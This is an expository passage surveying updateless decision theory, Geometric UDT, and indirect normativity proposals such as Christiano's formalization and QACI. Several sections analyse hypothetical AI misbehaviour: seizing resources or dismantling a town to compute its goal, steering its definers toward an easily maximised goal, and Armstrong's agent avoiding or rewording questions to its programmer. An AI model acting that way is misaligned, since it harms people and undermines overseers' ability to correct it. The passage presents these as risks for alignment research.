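An agent can also keep its commitments but change the prior behind them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin give two rules for this in *Open-minded updatelessness* and compare them in a game where Alice and a predictor each choose to dare or swerve. The predictor moves first, but it foresees how Alice will respond. Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares after it swerves. She has only thought of sensible predictors, which swerve if they foresee that she will dare whatever they do, so she plans to do this and expects to get 0.

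Then the predictor dares. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does, and she decides she should have given this a prior credence of, say, 0.2. Under the revised prior, always daring is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2 to her. Swerving whenever the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then dare.

Under the first rule, she follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, so she swerves. A sensible predictor can exploit this by daring on purpose to make her think of crazy ones, and she then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by continuing to dare. Under the second rule, she revises her policy only if that doesn't let anyone exploit her. Here it would, so she keeps daring. She gets 0 from sensible predictors but crashes into the crazy ones, which is worse on average by her revised prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer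 the first rule. That seems right for a credence of 0.2, and at any credence below 0.1 she should dare under both rules.

Neither rule stops the weekly payments, since learning the digit reveals no new possibility. But Macé, Clifton and Kollin add that an agent might also discover better principles for setting priors, and that this could matter especially for priors about logic. They leave this to future work. Demski's essay takes up the idea by imagining people who know exactly what they value and want to build an AI that follows UDT. They would like to give it their own prior but can't say precisely what that is, so they would want it to learn which prior they endorse. He thinks any agent still working out its prior is in the same position, and so has a reason to be partly updateful.

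A reader replied that ordinary UDT can already learn this way. Suppose one envelope holds $100, another brings a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the one with $100. The reply works when each hypothesis concerns only what happens if that hypothesis is true. The lizard example doesn't meet this condition, because the lizards reward an agent in their world for what it would do on Earth.

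### Wrong about mathematics once

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks how far back an updateless agent should go for its prior. Some defenders of UDT would go back to before the agent existed, since its makers may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point the agent has no evidence about the universe. Wyeth thinks the problem gets much worse if the agent also goes back to before it learned logical facts, and would not build a robot that way, because one early mistake in mathematics may make it "follow a stupid strategy forever".

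An ordinary Bayesian with a bad prior may also never recover, but Wyeth expects that reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. Under UDT, later evidence doesn't provide this correction. Suppose the agent's prior mistakenly assigns a credence of one half to a digit being odd, when any calculator would show that it is even. The agent will still hand over $100 every week, even after it proves that the digit is even.

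Wyeth instead has the agent choose commitments by evidential decision theory (EDT), using everything it knows at the time. This is called Son of EDT, because the agent starts out with EDT and turns itself into something else. If it hears of Omega's game before it knows the digit, it commits to paying. If it first hears of the game when Omega names the digit, it refuses to pay from the first week. Its commitments at least reflect the mathematics it had done when it made them.

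Wyeth admits that Son of EDT may inherit UDT's problem. An agent that can rewrite itself might do so as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing, and the rewrite would then bind it just as a bad prior does. The agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, which would help, but nothing guarantees this. Evidential decision theory also doesn't recommend that an agent keep using it, so the agent could go through a series of increasingly strange rewrites and end up with a policy nobody can understand. Wyeth answers that no decision theory makes it safe to hand "a newborn agent a screwdriver", and that its makers should let it mature before letting it rewrite itself.

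### Would an updateful agent rewrite itself?

The main argument for paying forever is that any other agent would want to change itself. Suppose an agent will pay for 100 weeks and then stop, and money counts for 99% as much each week as it did the week before. Before the agent knows the digit, it values the payments after week 100 at 0.99^100 × $495,000, or about $181,000. It would therefore give up to that amount to become an agent that never stops. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay makes this argument and adds that UDT departs from what is best in the actual case only when it has a good reason.

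Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good reason, as the lizards show. He also said in 2024 that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would keep their own rule, and he suspected that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself because of its ignorance. A commenter thought UDT probably fails this test in general. A person's decision when programming an AI may be good evidence of what other people do, while the AI's decision a thousand years later may be good evidence of what other AIs do. From the person's point of view, the AI would then be choosing for the wrong reasons, so the person would rather fix its choice in advance. Demski replied that a proof would have to assume there are no such differences.

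*Understanding Trust* sketches three such proofs. The first is for the version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, which means the agent expects the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, the agent has another that leads to the same outward behaviour, in which it only pretends to rewrite itself and then acts as the rewritten agent would have. By fairness, it expects the same utility from both, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

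Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no later self has to be trusted. They want an agent that trusts its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. The original version of UDT comes closer, because it chooses one act at a time, still using the prior. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. The second theorem assumes that such failures don't occur.

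In the more ambitious third theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT but not which acts that self will choose. Each rewrite may change only one response. Forcing a later act must be worth the same as pretending to force it and then doing it anyway, which excludes the commenter's case of the person and the AI. The agent must also either know or overestimate the value of its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption is strong.

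These theorems partly resolve Demski's doubt, but not Wyeth's objection. The first theorem holds for any prior that meets the fairness condition, however foolish. An agent with half its credence on the lizards can meet it, because the lizards reward behaviour, and that agent will refuse Omega on Earth forever without wanting to change its rule. A very broad prior may not meet the condition, since it will probably include worlds that reward or punish the rewriting itself. So an agent's willingness to keep its rule is no evidence that it started from a sensible prior.

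The proofs also leave out logical uncertainty. To include it, the agent would have to treat its own changes of mind as observations, but a sentence listing all its future prices is far too large for a logical inductor to have priced already. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished remedy, Bayesian Logical Induction, sets the prices of these very large sentences so that each day's change of mind counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. But his conditions still allow an agent to be certain, every day, that its prices won't change tomorrow. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would make a logically updateless agent possible. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of UDT that they describe as not very good, and they did not prove that it would keep its own rule.

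## Values about mathematical objects: the puppies and rainbows case

So far, mathematics has mostly determined how much an agent gets of something ordinary, such as money or paperclips. An agent can also care about mathematical objects themselves, such as patterns in John Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines each generation from the one before. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Whether a puppy-like shape appears in the trillionth generation of some starting pattern is therefore a logical fact, even if nobody ever runs the pattern.

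Most people who like such shapes want to see them on a screen, but someone could also want more of them to exist in the abstract. This preference can matter to an agent's decisions even though nobody can change mathematics. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some enormous starting pattern contains a working copy of the agent's own program. The copy does whatever that program outputs, so the agent's decision determines part of the pattern's history.

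### Preferences about what programs do

UDT allowed for such preferences from the start. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai gives the agent a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of what the programs do when they run. The physical universe is one of these programs and contains the agent's program. If the agent doesn't know which program the universe is, the list includes all the candidates.

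Suppose there are two candidates, and what the agent wants in one doesn't depend on what happens in the other. Its utility can then take the form ½ × U₁(E₁) + ½ × U₂(E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the two histories. This is the usual expected utility for someone with a credence of one half in each candidate. Dai's general form also covers preferences that don't split up this way. For example, a music lover might want a certain symphony to exist in at least one of the two universes and see no value in a second copy. Dai called translating human preferences about things like puppies into preferences about programs a major unsolved problem.

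Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define utility over computations for a different reason. An agent that wants paperclips may discover that the best theory of physics describes quantum fields, not paperclips. Kosoy and Appel avoid this difficulty by assigning value to the computations that physical processes carry out. The relevant computations might be simulations of the physics that defines a diamond, if the agent wants diamonds, or the agent's own program running on its own experiences, if the agent is selfish.

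The agent then has to work out which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program to the extent that the physical facts would differ if the program's output did. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp shows red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The probabilities differ by 0.7, so the agent concludes that the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The true figure could be higher, because a closer look at the physics might reveal other traces of the output.

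This test makes sense only if the agent doesn't know the output. Kosoy remarks that if you ask whether the universe is running 2+2, the answer is always yes. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because it represents this ignorance with a set of probability distributions rather than a single credence for each output. With ordinary credences, the test would count almost every program as always running.

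A UDT agent chooses for every copy of its program, including copies run with false memories. Kosoy and Appel instead have their agent take responsibility for an act only if the universe really ran its program at each earlier step it remembers, because they think an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory.

Their theory also requires that running more computations never makes things worse. This makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent must rank death below any amount of suffering. Kosoy calls the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of had a strange philosophical consequence. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove the requirement.

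Kosoy and Appel hold that a puppy in the Game of Life has value only if something physical runs the pattern. Someone who cares about patterns in the abstract values the puppy even if nothing physical runs it, and that makes it harder for an updateless agent to learn what people value.

### When UDT ignores what it could learn

Many people expect that human values are too complicated to write down, so a highly capable AI would have to learn them. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) asks whether an AI that follows UDT could learn them. Demski supposes that the AI's makers have narrowed human values down to two hypotheses, puppies or rainbows, and give each a credence of one half. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100. If people value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to make. Whichever one people don't value is worth nothing.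 The AI can tell whether it is in the puppy world or the rainbow world within three seconds of starting up.

There are four policies to compare.

| Policy | Expected value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Expected value if each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

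If the utility under each hypothesis depends only on that hypothesis's own world, making whatever people value has an expected utility of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95, and UDT chooses it. The AI learns in this case, as it did with the two envelopes.

Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, utility depends equally on what happens in both worlds. If people value rainbows, they value those the AI would have made in the puppy world as much as those it makes in their own. Always making rainbows then has an expected utility of ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, because the rainbows in both worlds count under the rainbow hypothesis. Making what people value still has an expected utility of 95, because under each hypothesis only one world contains what people value. An AI following UDT therefore makes rainbows in both worlds, even after seeing conclusive evidence that people value puppies.

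The evidence has no effect because it no longer changes the value of any outcome. In either world, the prior gives a universe of rainbows a value of ½ × 100 = 50 and a universe of puppies a value of ½ × 90 = 45.

UDT also stops learning if people care somewhat less about the other world than about their own. If they care about it a fraction n as much, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + n), which is more than 95 when n is above 0.9. When the two goods differ more in value, a weaker concern for the other world is enough. If a universe of puppies were worth only 50, UDT would ignore the evidence whenever n was above 0.5.

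Demski argues that people in one world can care about the other without believing it is real. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world. Even without a simulation, if mathematical statements are true or false, mathematics already contains an adequate description of both worlds, including what the AI does in each. A person who values puppy-like patterns in the abstract will also value the ones in that description. Demski calls hypotheses under which people care about other worlds "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Appel.

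The simplest remedy would be to give nosy hypotheses a credence of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. He calls values that aren't nosy "nice neighbors". One commenter objected to the name because people with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured, and that objection supports Demski's view.

### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski's remedy, Geometric UDT, treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. He presents it as a concrete version of the ideas in *Open-minded updatelessness* and says it could handle uncertainty about which prior is right equally well.

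The agent first works out what an updateful agent would do. This is the fallback, the policy it follows if the hypotheses can't agree on anything better. In the example, the fallback is to make what people value. It scores 90 by the puppy hypothesis and 100 by the rainbow hypothesis. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

(U_P(π) − 90) × (U_R(π) − 100),

where U_P and U_R are the policy's scores by the two hypotheses. This is Nash's bargaining product, which Demski had earlier applied to Omega's repeated offers.

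A commenter noticed that the formula needs another condition because two losses multiply to a positive number. An AI that made nothing would score 0 under both hypotheses, and the product would be (−90) × (−100) = 9,000. So the agent must consider only policies that score at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis.

In Demski's example, no trade can help both sides. Suppose the AI gives a share a of the puppy world to rainbows and a share b of the rainbow world to puppies. The puppy hypothesis gains 90 × (b − a) and the rainbow hypothesis gains 100 × (a − b), so if one gains, the other loses. The highest possible product of these gains is zero. Both the fallback and an equal swap achieve this, so the theory is indifferent between them. But it rules out always making rainbows, which would lower the puppy hypothesis's utility by 90. Ruling this out reduces the expected value under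 the prior from 100 to 95.

Trade becomes worthwhile if each good is three times as productive in the other's world. A rainbow world full of puppies is worth 270 under the puppy hypothesis, and a puppy world full of rainbows is worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis. A full swap gains 200 for rainbows and 180 for puppies, and the product of these gains, 36,000, is the highest possible. A plain UDT agent also chooses the swap, which is worth ½ × 270 + ½ × 300 = 285 under the prior, compared with 95 for the fallback.

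The swap has the same structure as the deal between the paperclip and staples agents. It also has the same drawback, since people who value puppies will see their AI fill the universe with rainbows. They gain only if they care about puppies in a world that isn't theirs, so they get nothing if the AI's makers are wrong to think they do.

Geometric UDT and plain UDT differ, for example, if rainbows are still three times as productive in the puppy world but puppies are only 10% more productive in the rainbow world.

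| Policy | Score by the puppy hypothesis | Score by the rainbow hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Full swap | 99 | 300 | 199.5 |
| Always make rainbows (plain UDT) | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Geometric UDT | 124.5 | 215 | 169.75 |

Plain UDT leaves the puppy hypothesis with nothing to gain half a point on average. Geometric UDT fills the rainbow world with puppies and gives about 72% of the puppy world to rainbows, so both hypotheses score higher than under the fallback.

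Demski points out that such an agent still behaves like a UDT agent, but with a different prior. He distinguishes the "honest" prior, which represents the makers' beliefs, from the "fair" prior, which results from the bargain. In the last example, the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/13, or about 77%. At that probability, puppies and rainbows are equally valuable in the puppy world, so the agent is willing to divide that world between them. The makers still believe the odds are even, and the extra weight on puppies only prevents the AI from neglecting puppies.

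### Objections to the bargain

A commenter on Demski's essay thought that always making rainbows was the right answer to the original example, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and there is no point in finding out which world is real if neither hypothesis distinguishes between the worlds. The commenter suggested that this answer looks wrong because real people don't assign 50% credence to each of two fixed goals. People want the AI to follow a good process for working out what they value, and a properly built AI would do that instead of averaging over the hypotheses.

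Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if "half puppies, half rainbows" is the best description of what people want. But he said that if the numbers represent people's uncertainty about their true values, the best result is whatever satisfies those values. The commenter replied that this distinction makes no difference when both hypotheses are nosy, because the expected value still favours rainbows.

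Demski then said the disagreement was about whether an agent should always maximise its own estimate of expected utility. He thought an agent could sometimes do better with a policy that it knows scores higher on its true values, whatever they are. He compared this to how some statisticians look for methods that work whatever the true state of the population.

Geometric UDT does give such a guarantee, but only in comparison with the updateful policy. In the original example, if people truly value rainbows, always making them scores 200 and Geometric UDT scores 100, so Geometric UDT isn't better than plain UDT under every hypothesis about what people value. The case for it has to be that a higher average doesn't justify total failure under one hypothesis. It is reasonable to want a powerful AI to avoid such failure, but this doesn't follow from maximising expected value with the honest prior.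 Demski came to see some merit in the objection, and granted that the usual reason for wanting an AI to learn our values assumes that those values aren't nosy.

Another commenter proposed telling the AI to match the values it observes around it instead of trying to make things right everywhere. This corresponds to the first column of the table of policies, where UDT learns without any bargaining. It is a good solution if people care only about their own world, but it overrides any concern they have for other worlds.

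A technical problem arises when two hypotheses are exactly opposed. Suppose we add a hypothesis that people want as much purple paint as possible and another that they want as little as possible. Any change that helps one hurts the other, so both must gain zero. The product for the full swap then falls from 36,000 to 200 × 180 × 0 × 0 = 0. The fallback also scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the swap. A commenter asked whether a single such pair is really enough to cause this, and Demski replied that it is, unless he had made a mistake.

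The agent could leave the pair out of the product while still refusing to harm either hypothesis, which would restore the swap. But that isn't enough if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, since no policy can then benefit one hypothesis without harming another. Demski expects this to be common when an AI gets its hypotheses from machine learning, which tends to produce a very broad range. He suggests that the bargain might need to include only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably contains the true human values. Someone would then have to choose which hypotheses to exclude before the AI had learned what people value.

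The result also depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty into parties. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) proposes that only differences in what the agent might care about should count as separate parties. If there is one party, the agent follows plain UDT, and if every fact separates one party from another, it is fully updateful. In Omega's offer about a digit of pi, an agent that treats the odd and even cases as one party pays the $100. An agent that treats them as separate parties refuses, because paying would leave the even case $100 worse off than the fallback. Demski says this picture isn't fully worked out, and it doesn't determine which division an agent should use.

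### Does all of mathematics count?

If an agent can care about mathematical objects, we must ask how many it should take into account. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggested making this the default assumption in decision theory. He argued that we can't rule it out, and that we may care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. The agent would then have preferences over statements of set theory and try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai later wrote, in a discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, that Tegmark's idea still strongly influenced him.

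Wyeth, who criticised UDT for relying on an early prior, sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse. Agents imagine many possible computations because this helps them succeed in the real universe, and Wyeth thinks it is a mistake to conclude that all those computations exist. Wyeth also doubts that any practical agent could form preferences over all of mathematics. An agent that did would probably lose out to rivals that cared only about our universe. In the full swap, for example, an AI that gives up its own world for another world's good has fewer resources to compete with a rival that keeps everything.

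In reply, Dai argued from simplicity. A very short program can run every possible program by doing a few steps of each in turn and adding new ones as it goes. A program that produced only our universe would probably be longer, because it would have to specify our universe's particular laws. If simpler hypotheses are more likely, the whole collection is more likely than our universe alone. Wyeth objected that the hypothesis must also specify where we are in the collection, which adds back whatever length the shorter program saved. Wyeth also thought it circular to call the collection simple because a short program generates it, since this assumes that the universe is the output of a program. Dai answered that large collections look simple by almost any standard that doesn't penalise size, and that such a penalty seems doubtful given how vast our universe already is.

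Dai also asked why a single universe should happen to have physical constants that allow life. Wyeth questioned whether anyone knows enough about other possible constants to say they would rule out life.

Their views were closer than this suggests. Wyeth gave about one-third credence to the hypothesis that our universe belongs to a multiverse of this general kind, but expected a superintelligent AI to find good reasons to dismiss it. Dai couldn't see what those reasons might be, since no observation seems able to count against the hypothesis and nobody has even outlined a philosophical argument against it. Wyeth later admitted that the discussion was shifting his intuitions slightly towards Dai's view.

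Even if Wyeth were completely right, the problem of nosy values would remain. Such values require only that mathematical statements be true or false, and a person can care about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life while being certain that no such patterns exist physically. Wyeth's being right also wouldn't help an AI that had already adopted UDT with a credence of one third in the multiverse, because the AI would keep taking the multiverse into account, as it does the lizards.

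## A utility function defined by a computation too long to run

The AI choosing between puppies and rainbows could learn what people value by observing its world for three seconds. Some proposals would instead make an AI's goal depend on a mathematical fact. The AI's makers define a calculation whose result measures how good things are, and the AI tries to maximize that result, even though nobody, including the AI, can finish the calculation.

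People use such a roundabout goal because they can't write down what they value. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* therefore defines the utility of a world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Christiano (2012) defined it precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

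### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano builds the definition in four steps.

1. Take detailed recordings of one person's brain. Let H be the model of a brain that a brute-force search would find to explain them.
2. Let T be an idealised computer with no limits, such as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
3. Let H use T for any purpose and for as long as H likes.
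4. Let U be the number, from 0 to 1, that H finally enters. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about what U probably is, as people can, so nobody has to run the computation. For example, Christiano expects the AI to realise that U would be lower if it tortured anyone.

He imagines that H would begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some colleagues, who might be copies of H or people from simulated worlds like Earth. They could then spend as long as they needed on ethics. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, which announced the proposal, he explains that people under threat of catastrophe can leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

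The AI can affect U the way an agent could affect a pattern in the Game of Life. H could use T to simulate our world, including the AI, and enter a high number if the simulated AI behaves well. One reader described this as a trade. The people in the calculation care about our world but can't act in it, so the AI acts there for them in exchange for a high number, since their number is all it cares about.

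Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI, and he warned against running an AI with it.

A later proposal, the "question-answer counterfactual interval" or QACI, divides the reflection into short sessions. Leake and Persson work out its mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. In outline, a user's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, the "question", and some time later she saves a file, the "answer". The AI's goal is the utility function she would have given in her answer if the question had been "what should the utility function be?" The random data is used only to pick out this user and session from the rest of history.

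She can also answer with a formula that refers to a further session, which takes her notes as its question, so the chain of sessions can be as long as she likes. The real session is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't tamper with it. Each session passes on only a gigabyte of notes, though, and an accident such as spilling coffee on the keyboard could spoil every later session. One suggested safeguard is to ask a thousand versions of each question and discard garbled answers.

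### What waiting is worth

An AI with such a goal has to act on its credences about the output. Suppose it can permanently fill an empty continent with either gardens or libraries. It has a credence of 0.6 that the output favours gardens and 0.4 that it favours libraries. The favoured option is worth 100 and the other nothing. The AI can also keep the continent empty until it has worked out which one the output favours, but waiting lowers its utility by c.

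| Choice | If the output favours gardens | If it favours libraries | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Libraries now | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Half of each now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, then build the favoured good | 100 − c | 100 − c | 100 − c |

Waiting is better than building gardens now as long as c is below 40. If 2% of the remaining land erodes each year, the AI should be willing to wait up to 25 years for the answer, because about 60.3% of the land would be left after 25 years (0.98^25 ≈ 0.603) and less than 60% after 26.

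This assumes waiting is certain to bring an answer, which is optimistic when nobody can finish the calculation. If more thought has a one in four chance of settling the question, and the AI otherwise builds gardens, waiting is worth ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 60 − c, or 70 − c. The AI should then wait only if c is no more than 10.

More thought might also produce an argument that is persuasive but not conclusive. If such arguments point to the favoured good 90% of the time, whichever good that is, following one is worth 90, so the AI should give up as much as 30 to have one. If they are right only 60% of the time, they are worth nothing, because even after an argument for libraries, gardens would be just as good a choice.

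### Acting on a bad guess

These figures depend on the AI's credences being sensible. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.99 in gardens when the available evidence supports only 0.6. It will expect to gain at most 1 from waiting, so if the delay loses 5, it will build gardens immediately. At the better credence, it gives up an expected 95 for an expected 60. A logical inductor's long-run guarantees wouldn't prevent this, because the AI makes the choice only once.

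One commenter on Christiano's announcement worried that the AI might seize computers and raw materials before it knew what it valued, because those resources are useful for almost any goal. Another feared that it would "eat the universe" to get enough computing power to work out U.

Extending the example shows when this would happen. With its present hardware, the AI has a one in four chance of settling the question, and its prospects are worth 70. If it dismantled a nearby town to build computers, it would be certain to succeed, and its prospects would be worth 100. Suppose it thinks the output might count the loss of the town as −1,000. It will leave the town alone if it gives this a probability above 3%, because the expected loss would then exceed the gain of 30. So the AI needs only a little knowledge of human values to avoid this disaster, but it needs that knowledge before it becomes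 powerful.

One commenter replied that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise U could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That is plausible but not certain, because it may be much easier to see that computers are useful than to predict what simulated philosophers would say about a town. The same commenter was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything. Critics of QACI also raise this possibility. An AI that can't tell which acts raise its utility may never act, out of caution.

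### Misreading the definition

Another objection is that the AI may not be able to reason about U as well as people can, contrary to Christiano's assumption. Suppose the makers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. They also make the definition start by searching for the recordings that produce this code. The definition still picks out the same person, and people can still say that U would be lower if the AI tortured someone. But the AI can't work this out from the definition, because it can't recover the recordings.

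Christiano answered that the AI could notice that people are good at predicting one another, and then watch or ask them. The objector replied that the AI would need some model of people before it could ask anything useful, and that nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" for it. In the case of the hash, Christiano's answer is stronger than it looks, because an AI that found the original recordings on somebody's hard drive could check them against the code almost at once. Observing the world can therefore settle a mathematical question that is too hard to calculate. The AI still has to realise that a file in the physical world bears on its goal, and the objector is right that nothing in the definition guarantees this.

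Christiano later preferred to define utility by what people who will really exist would say about their own future. An AI that can gain power has to be good at predicting the real world anyway, but it may have little practice predicting imaginary people with unlimited computers.

### Influencing the definition

If the people in the calculation simulate the AI, its decisions can affect both them and the number they enter. It might act to make them choose a definition of U that is easy to maximise. The commenter who raised this at first thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The commenter accepted the reply that the calculation takes no input from outside, and that H and H's colleagues shouldn't simulate the AI, or any other dangerous AI, until they can do so safely. But they do have to simulate the AI eventually, or at least reason about it, because otherwise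 nothing it does can affect U, so the protection depends on their judgement.

In another respect, a goal of this kind makes an AI less likely to manipulate people. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers an agent that acts on its current values while it is still learning new ones. If it can predict that its programmer will answer "no" to a question, it may avoid asking, or word the question to get a "yes". Suppose such an agent currently values only gardens and expects that asking would make it value only libraries. By its current values, asking scores 0 and not asking scores 100, so it doesn't ask.

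An AI whose goal is the output of a fixed calculation has no such reason to stay ignorant. If the output favours libraries, it does so whether or not the AI finds out, so the AI values asking at 100 and not asking at 60.

### What could go wrong with the reflection

Even if the AI reads the definition correctly, H, the person in it, may reach a bad answer. One reader imagined being locked in a box for life to answer a moral question, and thought he might go mad or answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer could arrange good surroundings and company. Others thought this would create new dangers, since H might create an attractive companion and lose interest in the task for good. H would also have the difficult job of building a whole society while keeping everyone's values from drifting.

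Christiano pointed out that H would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might then think differently about whether hypothetical people matter. H and H's colleagues may also be selfish, and tell the AI to serve them instead of the people outside. These objections seem to me the most serious, because an AI that predicts U more accurately will only carry out the mistake more faithfully, and nobody can inspect the calculation to find where it went wrong.

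H might also start a program that never stops, and then U would be undefined. The definition could let H safely run any program that takes less than a million years, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run longer ones too, so he couldn't impose a fixed time limit on every program. A reader suggested giving T an extra instruction that reports whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can have such an instruction, but T is imaginary, and the reader thought it would make U only slightly harder to reason about.

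### A button that someone will push tomorrow

An agent's utility can also depend on an endless future, so that no finite calculation settles it. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to push a button at some time, but can do so on any day. In Demski's (2020) version, from *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, pushing the button has utility 10 and never pushing it has utility −10.

We can treat the agent on each day as a separate agent. If they all follow the rule "push the button unless you can prove that a later agent will push it", today's agent can reason as follows.

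1. Tomorrow's agent will follow the same rule, so it will leave the button alone only if it has proved that a later agent will push it.
2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
3. So either tomorrow's agent or a later one will push the button.
4. I can therefore leave it alone today.

Every agent can reason this way, so nobody ever pushes the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive formal reasoning can lead a self-modifying AI to put off an important task forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to step 2, where each agent treats the next agent's system of logic as reliable. The problem depends on there being no last day, because an agent on the last day could not prove that a later one would act, and so would push the button itself.

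Designers can build agents that push the button, but these agents don't trust their successors the way a self-improving AI apparently needs to. One commenter thought problems with infinitely many steps were an unreasonable test of a theory. Another asked whether a wonderful civilisation that dies out after some fixed time could ever be almost as good as one that never ends. Anyone who answers "no" has a preference much like the one about the button.

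### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Demski uses the button to argue against a common picture of utility, in which a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, utility is a function that assigns a number to each world, and a program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. The last requirement excludes the preference about the button, though it looks harmless because an agent presumably has to use its utility function.

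To see why, we can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and a 0 on every other day. Suppose a program could estimate the utility of any world to within 1. Given the world with only zeros, it must print a number within 1 of −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say 1,000. It would print the same number for a world whose first 1 comes at digit 1,001, because it would read the same 1,000 zeros, but the utility of that world is 10. So no such program exists.

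Adding a digit at the front to record whether the agent ever pushes the button would mean the program needs only that digit. But the new notation would also allow a 1 followed by zeros forever, which doesn't describe any world.

Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who in the 1960s developed a theory in which an agent assigns values directly to propositions, such as "I push the button today". It needs no complete worlds. If A and B can't both be true, their values must satisfy

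U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "A or B" lies between the values of A and B. For example, someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "one or the other" between the two.

*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives two further reasons to prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to Savage's. Savage keeps acts separate from states of the world, so his agent has no credences about its own acts, whereas in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory "I choose X" is a proposition like any other. Savage also requires the agent to have preferences among all possible pairings of states and consequences, including acts it considers absurd, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent can leave out whatever it thinks is impossible.

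For the button, the agent only needs a credence that it will ever push it, and doesn't have to calculate the utility of a whole world. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a credence of ½ that it will never push the button, ¼ that it will push it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. If the first day passes without a push, its credence in "never" rises to ⅔ and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a push, it falls to −6. Pushing the button today is worth 10, so the agent pushes it at once.

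Demski would replace the fixed credences in this example with those of a logical inductor, so that utility becomes something the agent keeps estimating. He admits that such an agent could still procrastinate forever if delay had some real benefit. Suppose that pushing the button is worth only 5 until a certain program stops, and 10 afterwards. The program will run forever, but the agent can't prove this, and its credence that the program will stop stays at 0.9. Waiting for it to stop therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is better than 5, so the agent waits forever and gets −10. Its credences can satisfy the logical induction criterion throughout, because the criterion doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about programs that never stop.

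### Can a utility function do the same job?

A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that an agent shouldn't need to know fundamental physics before it can value anything, but denied that this was a reason to give up utility functions, because a utility function can use terms the agent already has. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, and can value outcomes described using that model. If the agent later learns that people consist of atoms, it can predict their behavior in more detail without changing its utility function. I find this convincing for preferences about people or buttons. Demski doubted that it would work for all human values, since people move between very different ways of describing the world and may have to work out how the values expressed in each fit together.

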